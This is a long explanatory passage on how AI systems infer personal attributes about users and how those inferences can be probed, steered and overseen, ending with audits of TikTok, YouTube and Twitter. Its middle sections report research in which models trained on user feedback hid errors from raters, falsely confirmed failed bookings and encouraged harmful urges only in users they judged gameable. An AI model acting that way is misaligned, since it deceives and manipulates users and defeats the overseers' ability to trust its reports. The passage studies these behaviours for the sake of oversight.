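A probe trained on the 128 numbers reads each attribute. In Llama-3.1-8B, these probes matched the model's own most probable answer 77 per cent of the time, compared with 80 per cent for probes on the full activations and 41 per cent for probes on random numbers. Compressing the activations to 128 numbers therefore loses little. But the answers used as labels are not very stable. On average, between 22 and 28 per cent of the versions of a question produced an answer that differed from the majority answer.

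The model also may not have drawn the conclusion by the time the conversation ends. The 128 numbers only have to contain enough information for the second copy to reproduce the answer. If the conversation was about lecture notes, the numbers could encode that topic, and the second copy could infer a university education from it when the question arrives. The second copy might then make the inference only because someone asked, as a chatbot may when it describes its own user.

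### Steering the distilled reading

Changing the 128 numbers gives better evidence that they matter. To move the model's reading of income from "middle" to "low", Holmov and colleagues subtracted the average *v* for middle-income users from the average for low-income users and added the difference to the activations through **B**. They then asked the model the multiple-choice questions again and counted how many answers changed. They compared this method with steering on the full, uncompressed activations and with adding random numbers. The test covered 86 changes, with 50 conversations for each.

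| Model | Distilled reading | Full activations | Random vectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 78% | 21% | 13% |
| Qwen3-8B | 51% | 38% | 27% |
| OLMo-3-7B | 44% | 21% | 15% |

Intervening on the distilled reading clearly works best in all three models, though its advantage is much larger in Llama. These percentages describe answers to questions about the user, which the method was trained on. There is less evidence from ordinary requests, but in examples from Holmov and colleagues, the same kind of edit changed a film recommendation and a story's main character. They also found that the intent a model infers affects whether it refuses a request.

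The edits were not very precise. Editing one attribute in Llama-3.1-8B changed answers about the other twelve 37 per cent of the time on average. Some of this may reflect ordinary associations, such as the one between income and education. But in all three models, the directions for four attributes, including trust in AI and style of interaction, were nearly identical to one another. A user who tried to correct only what the model inferred about her trust in AI would probably also change what it inferred about her style of interaction.

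### Stated and inferred attributes

Researchers often train probes on messages in which users state the attribute outright. Holmov and colleagues tested whether such probes work on ordinary conversations. They put a statement such as "I don't have much money" in front of an unrelated request and trained probes on the resulting activations. They scored the probes by macro-F1, which ranges from 0 to 1 and weights every value of an attribute equally, however rare it is.

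In Llama-3.1-8B, the probes scored 0.99 on more examples of this kind and 0.43 on natural conversations, where guessing would score about 0.34. Results for the other two models were similar. Probes trained on natural conversations scored 0.70 on those and 0.72 on the explicit statements.

The 0.99 is less impressive than it looks, because the test examples used the same four phrasings for each attribute value as the training examples, with different requests after them. A probe could therefore score well by recognising a sentence. The comparison on natural conversations also favours the probes trained on such conversations, since the labels there are the model's own answers. Even so, a provider that tested its dashboard only on users who state their income would greatly overestimate how well it works for users like Alice, who do not.

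### Tracing an inference through individual neurons

Circuit tracing starts from a word that the model produces and works backwards to the parts of the network that contributed to it. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, do this with single neurons in Llama-3.1-8B. The study comes from Transluce, a research organisation that develops tools for inspecting AI systems, and Stanford University. It estimates the contribution of each neuron as

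contribution = activation × (change in output ÷ change in activation)

The second factor is a derivative, which measures how strongly the output would respond to a small change in the neuron. Arora and colleagues compute it in a single pass by replacing the network's nonlinear steps with linear approximations that hold for the given input. They then keep the neurons that account for at least 0.5 per cent of the output score.

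The method works well on a factual question. When the model named the capital of the state containing Dallas, the trace returned 257 neurons. Arora and colleagues picked out 23 with meaningful descriptions, including a group associated with Texas. When they suppressed that group, the model named the capital of a different state.

They then applied the method to gender. In one example, a user says that they lift heavy weights at the gym and asks for the kind of summary box that appears beside a Wikipedia biography. The researchers began the reply with the field "gender", and the model filled in "Male". To trace that word back to the relevant neurons, they checked how well each neuron's contribution separated examples of one gender from the rest. A neuron whose automatically generated description mentions gender markers separated the "male" examples perfectly.

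But a neuron can separate the examples without representing gender. Seven of the sixteen neurons listed for non-binary users are among twelve that Arora and colleagues excluded from their other circuits, because those twelve are active in every dataset and seem to carry no task-specific information.

Arora and colleagues describe the dataset as relatively contrived because it forces the model to state a gender. Alice's email doesn't require the model to state one, and the neurons involved in stating a gender may play no part in choosing an apologetic tone. Arora and colleagues also note that the model does not store its inferences at a fixed position in the text. This affects probes too, because a probe that reads only the last position could miss an inference that the model represents earlier in the conversation.

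### The Latent Mirror proposal

Huang, Yeh and colleagues describe Latent Mirror, a speculative application they have not built, which would combine several of these methods for ordinary users. In their example, a user notices that her assistant keeps recommending low-sodium recipes and short walking routes, and asks why. Latent Mirror searches her past conversations and the model's internal features for something the recommendations have in common. It suggests that the model has inferred that she has a chronic health condition, and shows her the passage responsible, in which she once mentioned a symptom in passing. She can then suppress the corresponding feature and compare the new recommendations with the old ones.

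Latent Mirror starts from a pattern the user has noticed in the system's actions and lets her test whether an inference about her explains it, whereas TalkTuner shows everyone the same four attributes. But Latent Mirror would have to find an inference that nobody had listed in advance, which is harder than anything Holmov and colleagues attempted. Huang, Choi and colleagues (2025) work on this problem in *Predictive Concept Decoders*, where they train a second model to answer free-form questions about the first from its activations. Huang, Yeh and colleagues warn that such a model may produce a plausible description that the activations do not support.

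They also see a risk to privacy, because a legible profile built from months of conversations, phone use and household devices would help an advertiser as well as a user trying to understand the system. They therefore want the rights of access, correction, erasure and portability to cover these representations.

### What a user could rely on

Alice could not use any of these methods on ChatGPT, because they require the model's weights and activations, which OpenAI keeps private. OpenAI or an auditor with access to the weights would have to run them for her.

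She could instead run her old conversations through an open-weight model at home, but its readings might not match ChatGPT's. When Holmov and colleagues compared their three models in pairs, each pair gave different readings for at least 25,000 conversations. The models represent users in partly similar ways. After a rotation to align the two sets of numbers, a reading transferred from one model to the other kept its meaning in 53 to 54 per cent of these cases, compared with 30 per cent for a random rotation. Transferred readings are therefore far too unreliable for finding out what a particular product inferred about a particular person.

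If a provider did offer a dashboard, Alice could treat each reading as a lead to follow up. Some readings would be weak evidence about her. Holmov and colleagues found that the distilled readings cluster tightly around a default user, who is male, European, middle-income, apolitical, emotionally neutral and well-intentioned. If the dashboard showed "male" after one short message, it might just be showing the default.

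She would learn as little from a missing entry on the dashboard as from one on a settings page, because whoever builds the dashboard chooses its attributes. None of the 13 attributes in the study concerns physical health or relations with a manager.

The controls would be more useful than the display if she used them carefully. Suppose she changes "stressed" to "neutral" and the draft becomes less apologetic. The wording may vary between attempts anyway, so she should first generate several drafts without the edit. The dashboard should also show her which other attributes changed and let her apply a random edit of the same size, since random edits changed 27 per cent of the answers in Qwen3-8B. If the real edit consistently changes the tone, and neither the random edit nor a change in another attribute can explain it, she has reasonable evidence that the inference affected her email.

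She should not expect the change to last. Steering alters the activations while the model is writing, but does not change her stored memories or past conversations. The model could draw the same inference from them in her next conversation. Holmov and colleagues leave it to future work to test whether an edited reading could persist from one turn to the next.

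## Why the person's own feedback is a weak check

Alice cannot read a commercial chatbot's activations, but she can rate its draft, rewrite the opening or give up and close the window. Most products rely on such reactions for everyday oversight because they are cheap and nobody has to define a good answer in advance. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, note that companies pay annotators but get users' ratings free, and that training on those ratings also serves their commercial interest in satisfying users. Usage figures serve a similar purpose. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026) describes tests of new versions of a family of social chatbots. The developers typically sent 10 per cent of traffic to the new version and 10 per cent to the old one, then compared how many people used each over a week and how much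 they used it.

All of this feedback responds to the action, *a*. Because different readings can lead to the same draft, a thumbs-up from Alice does not show that *z* is right. If she dislikes the draft, the problem may be the reading or only the prose. She gives no feedback on actions she never sees, such as the system passing an inference to an advertiser.

### The off-switch game

The theoretical case for leaving the decision to the person is still good. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) analyses a robot that is considering an action on a person's behalf. She knows the action's value to her, *U*, but the robot can only estimate it. The robot can act at once, switch itself off (which is worth 0), or propose the action and wait for her to either let it go ahead or switch it off.

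Suppose she always judges correctly, so she permits the action only when *U* is positive. Then

gain from waiting = E[max(*U*, 0)] − max(E[*U*], 0)

The first term is the expected value of letting her choose. The second is the best the robot can do alone, by acting if it expects a benefit and switching itself off otherwise. The gain is never negative, and it is positive whenever the robot thinks the action could either help or harm.

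For example, suppose an assistant could send Alice's email without showing it to her. It estimates an 80 per cent chance that the email is worth +10 to her, and a 20 per cent chance that it mentions something she would never tell her manager, which would make it worth −20. The expected value of sending it without asking is 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 20 = 4. If the assistant shows her the email first, she stops the bad one and the expected value rises to 0.8 × 10 = 8, so it should wait for her even though the email is probably fine.

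The gain from waiting comes from the information in her decision, so it shrinks if she makes mistakes. If Alice judges correctly with probability *q*, waiting is worth 12*q* − 4, and the assistant should send the email at once when *q* is below two thirds. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which should not let the child switch it off. They also show that a robot certain of *U* has no reason to wait for someone who might err. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) finds something similar in a model where the person first communicates a preference: if she is not fully rational, the system leaves its off switch alone only if it is uncertain about what she wants.

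### When the person sees less than the system

In the original game, the person knows everything the robot knows. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) drops that assumption. In its main example, a user wants an assistant to delete some files. Only the user knows whether her computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and only the assistant knows whether the code it has obtained is legacy or modern. The four combinations are equally likely. The table shows what running the code is worth to both of them. Not running it is worth 0.

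| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always asks, the user has to decide from her row alone. She refuses for version 1.0, where the average payoff is −1, and agrees for version 2.0, where it is +2. The expected payoff is (−1 + 5) / 4 = 1.

The assistant and the user do better if the assistant runs legacy code without asking and asks only about modern code. The user still refuses on version 1.0 and agrees on version 2.0, and the expected payoff rises to (3 − 1 + 5) / 4 = 1.75. No other pair of strategies does as well. The assistant therefore bypasses a perfectly rational user half the time, even though their payoffs are identical.

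The assistant's knowledge of the code corresponds to *z*. The user lacks this knowledge, so she would refuse legacy code on version 1.0 even though the code would have worked. Her refusal is therefore a less useful signal than in the original game, and the assistant has less reason to wait for it.

Garber and colleagues prove that always asking is optimal again if the user knows everything the assistant knows, or if the assistant can tell her all of it. Telling her only part of it may not help. In a variant with three operating system versions, the assistant always asks when the user can see only the first digit of the version number. When she can see the full number, the best strategy is for the assistant to run one type of code without asking. Her extra knowledge makes better outcomes possible, but only if the assistant sometimes acts alone. A dashboard that showed Alice a few of a system's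 readings therefore might not give the system more reason to consult her.

These results assume a single decision, a user who can answer without time or effort, and an assistant that shares her goals. Under those assumptions, she benefits when the assistant acts alone. A provider that also earns money from advertisers does not fully share Alice's goals, so she has less reason to let the assistant act alone.

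### Training on ratings from people with a partial view

Ratings also shape what a system does later, because providers train on them. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare or rate a model's outputs, a second model learns to predict their judgments, and training adjusts the first model to produce outputs that the second predicts people will favor. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote et al., 2024) examines what happens when the raters see only part of what the system did.

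Let *G* be the true value of what happened and *G*<sub>obs</sub> be the value a rater would expect from what she saw. Training on her ratings maximises the average of *G*<sub>obs</sub>. A system can raise that average by doing better work or by making the same work look better.

Lang and colleagues prove that if the same events always look the same to the rater, and training on feedback from a rater with a partial view produces behaviour that is not the best available, then at least one of two problems has occurred. One is deceptive inflation, in which raters overestimate the result by more than they would with the best behaviour, and the ratings rise. In their example, an assistant installs software and the rater reads only a log. The assistant can run the installation with a command that suppresses error messages. If the installation fails, the log contains nothing about the attempt, and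 the rater may assume that the assistant never tried. Unless the rater is suspicious enough of gaps in the log, the assistant learns to hide its errors.

The other is overjustification, in which the system puts too much effort into proving that it did well. If a successful installation normally produces no log output, a sceptical rater may assume the assistant skipped the task. The assistant then learns to produce a long, detailed log that the rater would rather not read.

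One remedy is to account for what the rater could see when interpreting her ratings. Lang and colleagues tried this on four small versions of the installation problem with a simulated rater. Standard training never found the best behaviour, and the adjusted method found it in three. In the fourth, the ratings were consistent with more than one account of what the rater wanted, so no method could have chosen between them from the ratings alone. The adjustment also requires knowing what each rater believes about the parts she cannot see. If the rater's only disadvantage is her limited view, *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025) suggests the simpler step of training the model that predicts her ratings on the same limited view.

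More recent work adds a checker that has access to more information. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games*, trained a second model to look for deception in the full record of an AI agent's actions. Penalising the agent for confirmed cases reduced deception in their tests.

### Targeting susceptible users

Everyone who uses a system sees only part of the picture, but some people are also easier to please with a bad answer. In 2024, Williams and colleagues tested whether a model trained on user feedback would learn to distinguish these people from other users. They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open-weight model, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users simulated by other language models.

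In one setting, the user asked the chatbot to make a booking, such as a flight, and the booking tool returned an error that the user could not see. Users tended to give poor ratings when the chatbot mentioned the error. After training, the chatbot often told users that the booking had succeeded, or tried to talk them out of booking.

In another setting, users told a therapy chatbot about an urge, such as wanting to take drugs. The researchers made some users "gameable", meaning that they approved when the chatbot encouraged the urge, while the rest approved of sound advice. Even when only 2 per cent of users were gameable, the trained model encouraged their urges and gave the others appropriate advice. It distinguished the two groups by cues in the users' background information, even when that information did not describe any user as gullible. Without being instructed to, the model learned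 to infer something about each user and exploit it.

A short calculation shows why training rewards this. Suppose 2 per cent of users are susceptible, and honest behaviour earns 0.70 approval from everyone. Targeting earns 0.90 from the susceptible users and leaves the others' answers unchanged. Average approval becomes

0.98 × 0.70 + 0.02 × 0.90 = 0.704

Average approval rises when the system gives the harmful answer only to the 2 per cent of users it picks out by inference, so training favours targeting. The other 98 per cent see no change and have nothing to report. The gain depends on the inference, because if the system gave everyone the harmful answer and approval among the other users fell to 0.40, the average would drop to 0.41.

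A provider watching the average rating would probably not notice a change of 0.004. The provider would need about 100,000 ratings of each version to distinguish that change from chance at the usual 5 per cent level, and even then the change would look like a small improvement.

Williams and colleagues found the behaviour hard to detect and to remove. When 2 per cent of users were gameable, the trained model scored no worse than the original on standard tests for flattery and toxic language. Adding safety training data, even up to 75 per cent of the total, did little to reduce the harmful behaviour. Using another model to filter harmful conversations out of the training data worked better, but in the booking setting the trained model then made subtler attempts to put the user off instead of giving false confirmations.

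The experiment shows that training can produce targeting when the feedback rewards it. But that feedback came from language models that the researchers prompted to play users, and the trained model is old and small by current standards. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about how often targeting happens in products.

Evidence from products shows the same incentive more clearly than it shows targeting. On 25 April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, and the update made it noticeably more sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions, and the company began withdrawing the update three days later. Futurism's *Flattening Flattery* quotes the company's explanation that it had added thumbs-up and thumbs-down data as a training signal, and that the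 changes weakened its main training signal. A similar change confined to 2 per cent of users would have been much harder to spot.

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, studied ratings submitted by users of Anthropic's chatbot Claude. They used a classifier to find conversations that could give users false beliefs, or in which users handed moral judgments or personal decisions to the chatbot. All three kinds received a higher share of thumbs-up than the average conversation. Ratings were also above average where users appeared to have adopted a false belief. They were well below average where users had acted on the chatbot's words in ways that did not fit their own values, often because those users expressed regret.

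So people mark down some harms, but only those they have noticed. The comparison is limited because the data come only from users who chose to rate and do not show how they would have rated a different answer. A bias in ratings also does not necessarily carry over directly to a trained model. Sharma and colleagues tested a preference model, which predicts which answers people prefer, and found that selecting the answers it scored highest did not much change the rate of such responses.

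### When the system changes the person

Feedback is harder to interpret when the system influences the preferences behind it. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) describes a recommender system that can expose a user, Bob, to conspiracy theories. Bob initially dislikes them and would score the first exposure −100, but that exposure turns him into a conspiracy theorist who scores each later one +100. After *n* exposures, the total is 100(*n* − 2), which is positive from the third exposure onwards. A system that maximises his total score over more than two steps will therefore convert him. Recommender systems trained to maximise clicks over time have an objective of this form, because each click expresses what the user wants at that moment.

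It is not obvious whose judgment should count instead. If the system follows Bob's initial preferences, it respects his wish to avoid conspiracy theories. But if he was already a conspiracy theorist when it learned his preferences, it will keep him one even if he later changes his mind. Carroll and colleagues compare eight possible objectives and find that each either permits undesirable influence or is too cautious to be practical. The most cautious objective allows an action only if every version of Bob would prefer the result to the system doing nothing, and in this example the system never acts. They also point out that the same numbers could describe influence most people would welcome, so the mathematics cannot determine which influence is legitimate.

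A system can also change what a person reveals. In *Disclosure Begets Disclosure*, Kaneko, Arai and Baldwin (2026) simulated 300 users, giving each one 24 attributes, such as age, income and health insurance, from a real respondent to a US census survey. Each user had 80 conversations with an assistant, which could consult summaries of earlier conversations in only one of two conditions. The researchers kept summaries in both conditions and measured how many attributes a model could correctly infer from them.

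By the later conversations, a model could infer more about users whose assistant had memory than about users whose assistant did not. This held for all four models tested. The difference arose after the assistant had replied. Users' opening messages revealed the exact value of an attribute about 21 per cent of the time in both conditions, but their later messages did so 18.5 per cent of the time with memory and 12.1 per cent without. The assistant with memory mentioned something from an earlier conversation in 38 per cent of its replies, often taking it for granted, and users confirmed it or let it pass. The next summary then included it.

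Kaneko and colleagues tested whether this process reinforces itself by removing the assistant's mentions of some attributes for ten conversations. Users then disclosed those attributes less, and the drop was about twice as large as the effect on the next message alone would predict. Each mention had therefore also made later mentions more likely.

This is a problem for oversight because a correction becomes part of *x*. Suppose the assistant writes "since you work nights" to Alice, who doesn't. Correcting the error reveals her working hours, but if she ignores it, it may be stored as a fact.

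Refusing to discuss a subject can also be revealing. When the researchers told the simulated users not to state their attributes, uninsured users declined to discuss health insurance 14 percentage points more often than insured ones. After a refusal, the model was more likely to guess that the user was uninsured, and its guesses became more accurate for uninsured users but less accurate for insured ones.

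Most of this evidence comes from language models simulating users, which may confirm or ignore things more readily than people do. In a pilot with eight people, the model inferred more new attributes about every participant when memory was on, although the researchers had asked participants not to state any.

The most effective remedy was instructing the assistant not to state, assume or ask for confirmation of personal attributes unless the user raised them. In the two models tested, this reduced what could be inferred to about the level without memory and kept most of the improvement in reply quality. But the instruction removes one of the few signs Alice has of what the system has inferred, so a provider that adopts it should show her the stored inferences elsewhere, such as on a memory page.

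### Delayed judgments and comparisons across users

One response to these problems is to ask people for their judgment later. *RLHS* (2025) proposes showing raters a simulated outcome of the advice before they rate it, so they do not have to predict whether it will work. After the GPT-4o update, OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* announced that the company would give heavy weight to users' long-term satisfaction.

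A small field study suggests that people's ratings of chatbot conversations can change over time. In *Stayin' Aligned Over Time* (2026), eight people rated 71 of their conversations both immediately and later. Some changed their ratings after seeing how the advice turned out or checking the facts. Trust fell, the only statistically significant change among the dimensions tested (p = 0.045). With so few people and several dimensions tested, this is weak evidence for a general decline or its size.

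Asking for feedback later works best when the outcome exposes the error. A traveller will find out that her flight was never booked, but Alice may never learn that her manager took her less seriously because of an email's tone, or that the tone came from an inference about her confidence. If the system has changed what the person wants, relying on a later judgment can make matters worse. In the example from Carroll and colleagues, Bob approves of his conversion in retrospect, so a system that maximises his final verdict scores higher by converting him, even if it can act only once. Most of the Claude users who had adopted false beliefs also continued to believe them.

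By comparing users, a provider can detect changes that no single user can see. In the calculation above, targeting raises approval among susceptible users from 0.70 to 0.90. Detecting that change would take about 30 ratings of each version from those users, compared with 100,000 from all users. A provider could therefore track approval separately for different groups and read the answers wherever it rises sharply, since higher approval alone does not show that the answers improved.

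It is hard to know which users to group together. Williams and colleagues exposed the targeting by giving the trained model two cases that differed only in the user's character traits and comparing its advice. They knew which traits to vary because they had designed the users. In a real product, the relevant cue could be something a tester would never think to vary. Grouping users by susceptibility would also require the provider to make another sensitive inference about them.

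A provider should still collect individual feedback. *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (2026) reports that user feedback contains information that language-model judges miss. A complaint can also prompt an investigation, even if nobody trains on it. But Alice sees only the answers the system gives her. To find out whether the system treats her differently from other people, she needs an audit across many accounts or a proxy overseer, such as a regulator or researcher, who can compare users' records for her.

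## Testing a recommender system from outside

A tester can make some comparisons between users without the provider's help. For example, they can open two accounts on a video app, behave differently on each, and count what the app recommends to each. This can show that a particular behaviour changes the feed, but not how the system represents the person behind the account.

### From behaviour to a ranking

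*Designing social media content recommendation algorithms for societal good* puts the number of new Twitter posts at about 400 million a day, of which a user reads a few hundred. A recommender system therefore works in stages. It removes clearly illegal posts, selects candidates for the user, and ranks them into a feed with advertisements in between.

To rank the candidates, the system predicts how the user will react to each one. In a common design, training gives every user a list of numbers, *u*, and every video a list of the same length, *v*. It adjusts both until the score

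*u* · *v* = *u*₁*v*₁ + *u*₂*v*₂ + …

tends to be higher for videos that the user watched than for others. Many platforms predict several reactions separately and add them up with different weights. According to Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023), in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, Twitter's system predicted ten kinds of engagement in April 2023, including replying to a tweet and lingering on it for at least two minutes.

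Nobody decides what the numbers in *u* stand for, and very different numbers can produce the same feed. Suppose Alice's list is (2, 1), a career video's is (1, 0) and a cookery video's is (0, 1). The career video scores 2 and the cookery video scores 1. If we rotate all three lists by 90 degrees, Alice's becomes (−1, 2), the career video's (0, 1) and the cookery video's (−1, 0), but the scores are still 2 and 1, so no one can work back from the feed to the numbers.

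Outside testers also have difficulty describing in words what a recommender system has inferred about a user. If Alice's feed fills with career videos, the system may represent her as someone who wants to leave her job. It may instead represent her as similar to people who like office comedies, or it may be showing everyone more career videos in January.

### Building paired accounts

A paired-account test rules out some of these explanations by changing one behaviour and holding everything else fixed. Suppose Alice has been watching videos about difficult managers and suspects that the app now treats her as a job-seeker. A tester could proceed as follows:

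1. Decide in advance which recommendations would point to the inference, such as videos about writing a CV.
2. Open pairs of accounts with the same stated age, language, location and type of device, and give both accounts in a pair the same viewing history.
3. Pick one account in each pair at random to watch videos about difficult managers. The other watches equally long and popular videos about something else.
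4. Collect both feeds at the same time, and have someone who does not know which account is which count the CV videos.
5. Repeat with new pairs. Include some in which both accounts behave identically, to measure how much two feeds differ by chance.

Giving two accounts the same history is difficult because each video an account watches changes its feed. In *When 'For You' Isn't For You*, Kaplan, Patel and colleagues (2026) solved this for TikTok by cloning accounts. They recorded the data the app sent to TikTok's servers while one account watched videos, altered the recording so that it appeared to come from a new account, and sent it again.

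To check the method, the researchers compared the next 200 recommendations for an account that had watched cooking videos, four clones of it, and three accounts with no history. The clones received about as many cooking videos as the original and considerably more than the accounts with no history. The researchers fetched the recommendations through a part of TikTok's interface that doesn't report the videos as watched, because scrolling through them would have changed the feeds.

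A difference between paired feeds shows that *x* affects *a*, but not which *z* connects them. If the accounts that watch videos about managers get more CV videos, the system may only have learned that the same people tend to watch both, without representing anyone as a job-seeker. That may make little difference to Alice if a colleague sees the CV videos on her phone and concludes that she is looking for a job.

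A tester who finds no difference between feeds may have counted the wrong kind of content. *The DSA's Blind Spot* (2026), an audit of TikTok, compared the commercial content that minors and adults receive. It found no evidence that the formal advertisements shown to minors depended on profiling. But other commercial posts, such as influencers' brand promotions, clearly followed the interests TikTok had inferred, so an auditor who counted only formal advertisements would have missed the profiling.

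### How many recommendations a test needs

Let *p*₁ and *p*₂ be the true shares of CV videos in the feeds of the two types of account. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference at the 5 per cent significance level, the tester needs about

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

recommendations from each type. The constant 1.96 corresponds to the significance level and 0.84 to the 80 per cent chance of detection. Telling a share of 20 per cent from one of 25 per cent takes 7.85 × (0.16 + 0.1875) / 0.0025, or about 1,090.

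This calculation assumes that the recommendations are independent, but those sent to one account all depend on the same history. The usual correction multiplies *n* by 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*, where *m* is the number of recommendations per account and *ρ* is the correlation between them. At 200 recommendations per account, the tester needs six accounts of each type if there is no correlation, but 60 of each type, or about 11,900 recommendations per type, if the correlation is 0.05. Scrolling further on the same few accounts hardly helps, because at that correlation even an endless feed from one account gives only as much information as 20 independent recommendations.

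Mistakes in sorting the videos also increase the number of recommendations needed. If the classifier misses a fifth of the CV videos in both feeds, their shares appear to be 16 and 20 per cent, and the tester needs about 1,440 independent recommendations instead of 1,090. Kaplan and colleagues sorted their videos with GPT-3.5 Turbo, which missed about a fifth of those that people had labelled as cooking.

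### Artificial accounts and donated histories

A tester controls everything an artificial account does, so the cause of a difference in recommendations is clear. But these accounts do not behave like people. The ones Kaplan and colleagues created had a single interest, skipped everything else, and never liked a video or followed anyone.

Donated histories show what a platform recommended to real people, including people in circumstances a tester would not think to imitate. However, donors differ in many ways at once. If donors who watch videos about managers also get more CV videos, a researcher cannot tell whether the viewing caused it, because many of them may also have searched for jobs. People who volunteer their data may also differ from those who do not.

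Researchers can also use artificial accounts to search for harmful feeds. *AutoLike* (Le, Elmalaki and colleagues, 2025) presents software that learns which interactions, such as liking a video, push TikTok's feed towards a chosen topic and sentiment. Such a search can show that the system will serve a harmful feed to at least one account, but not how many people receive one.

### Whether the controls change the feed

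Researchers can get the advantages of both methods by randomly assigning real users to different conditions. Mozilla, the organisation behind the Firefox browser, did this in 2022 to test YouTube's controls, using data from 22,722 volunteers. Mozilla's *Meager and inadequate* describes a browser extension that added a "Stop Recommending" button to videos. The button sent one of YouTube's own feedback signals to the site for four groups of volunteers and sent nothing for a control group.

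For Mozilla's *Does this button work?*, researchers paired each rejected video with the recommendations that followed and called a pair bad if the two videos were too similar. Assistants labelled about 40,000 pairs, and a model trained on their labels classified the rest. "Don't recommend channel" prevented 43 per cent of bad recommendations, removing the video from the watch history prevented 29 per cent, "Dislike" 12 per cent and "Not interested" 11 per cent.

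Only about 2.3 per cent of the control group's recommendations were bad. At that rate, detecting a reduction of 11 per cent takes about 52,000 independent pairs per group, so a study with a few dozen volunteers would probably not have detected it.

It is also debatable how much a dislike *should* change, since a user may dislike one video about a war and still want news of it. "Don't recommend channel" is clearer, and a user who clicks it would expect no more recommendations from that channel. Clicking it reduced them from about 0.4 to 0.1 per cent of all recommendations, though Mozilla could not rule out that some people had since watched the channel again.

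These results describe YouTube as it was in August 2022, when *How to Train Your YouTube Recommender to Avoid Unwanted Videos* (2023) tested it with artificial accounts. When it was published, the paper already warned that its description of the controls might be out of date.

More recently, Kaplan and colleagues used their cloned accounts to test TikTok's controls. An account first searched for a topic, watched 25 of the results, and then watched every video on that topic in its next 200 recommendations. The topic soon took up 44.5 per cent of the feed when it was cooking or sports betting, and 38 per cent when it was fitness. For accounts that skipped everything, the figures were 8.5 per cent for cooking and 1.5 per cent each for sports betting and fitness.

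In a first test, cooking videos made up 30.5 per cent of the videos shown to cloned accounts that kept watching them, 16 per cent for clones that skipped them, and 4.75 per cent for clones that marked them "Not Interested". The last figure was about the same as for an account with no personalisation. Each figure comes from 400 videos shown to only two accounts, and the significance test treated the videos as independent. If videos shown to the same account had a correlation of about 0.013, the difference between watching and skipping would no longer meet the 99 per cent threshold that Kaplan and colleagues used.

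Kaplan and colleagues ran the experiment five times per topic, which makes the results more convincing. They also added a phase in which some clones began watching the topic again. They counted a relapse when one of these clones received significantly more videos on the topic than a clone that kept rejecting them.

| Topic | Runs where "Not Interested" worked better than skipping | Relapses after skipping | Relapses after "Not Interested" |
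|---|---|---|---|
| Cooking | 3 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 2 of 5 |
| Fitness | 3 of 5 | 4 of 5 | 2 of 5 |
| Sports betting | 4 of 5 | 2 of 5 | 1 of 5 |

A relapse is not necessarily a fault, because someone who starts watching cooking videos again may want more of them. It is more worrying for someone trying to stop gambling, who might want an earlier rejection to count for more than one evening of watching gambling videos. But these clones watched every video on the topic that appeared, so the experiment does not show what a single lapse would do.

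The "Not Interested" button cut cooking videos by 84 per cent on TikTok and bad recommendations by 11 per cent on YouTube. The figures come from different platforms and years, and they also use different baselines. The 84 per cent is relative to an account that kept watching cooking videos. Someone tired of cooking videos would skip them anyway, and the reduction relative to skipping is about 70 per cent. The cloned accounts also rejected every cooking video they identified, which few people would do. TikTok places the button in the share menu or behind a long press, so some users may never find it. When Mozilla put a button directly on YouTube's videos, volunteers gave feedback about twice as often.

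Newer controls let users describe their interests in words. Instagram's *Introducing a new way to see and control your algorithm* (2025) announced a page called Your Algorithm, which shows an AI-generated summary of the topics the app has inferred and lets users type in topics they want to see more or less of. The page first covered Instagram's short videos, and by June 2026 it also covered the main feed and the Explore page. A reporter who tried it for Engadget's *Instagram wants you to personalize your Reels algorithm for 2026* (2026) was surprised by how quickly the recommendations adjusted. However, the app had labelled a skiing clip as snowboarding and offered no way to ask for fewer advertisements.

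Instagram's announcement gives no figures for how much the feed changes, and one reporter's impression is weak evidence. A tester could measure the change by cloning an account, typing "less running" into one copy, and comparing the share of running videos in the two feeds over the following weeks.

### What people engage with and what they say they want

Even a user with good controls has to keep correcting a system that learns mostly from her engagement. Milli and colleagues measured how far engagement differs from stated preferences. In February 2023, 806 Twitter users in the United States let a browser extension collect the first ten tweets in their personalised feed and the ten most recent tweets from accounts they followed. The users then saw all the tweets in random order and rated whether they wanted to see tweets like each one.

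Participants rated the personalised selection only 0.06 standard deviations higher than the chronological one, and they rated its political tweets 0.18 standard deviations lower than those in the chronological one. The tweets in the personalised selection expressed more anger (by 0.47 standard deviations) and more hostility towards the reader's political opponents (by 0.24). Yet Twitter's own experiments had found that people spent more time on the platform with the personalised feed.

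Ranking by stated preference also has problems. Milli and colleagues re-ranked about twenty tweets for each person by that person's stated preferences and kept the top ten. These tweets were less angry and less partisan, but mainly because fewer came from the other political side and they contained less hostility towards the reader's own side. Hostility towards opponents stayed about the same. A platform could choose from far more than twenty tweets, so its results might differ.

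Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026), in *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, found a similar gap on X (formerly Twitter). In late 2024 they asked 715 users about 19 basic values, such as tradition and caring, and used a language model to identify the values expressed in posts. They correlated each person's ranking of the values with what appeared in the feed. Posts from accounts people followed matched their stated values moderately well, with an average correlation of 0.302. The values the algorithm amplified correlated negatively with their stated values, at −0.150.

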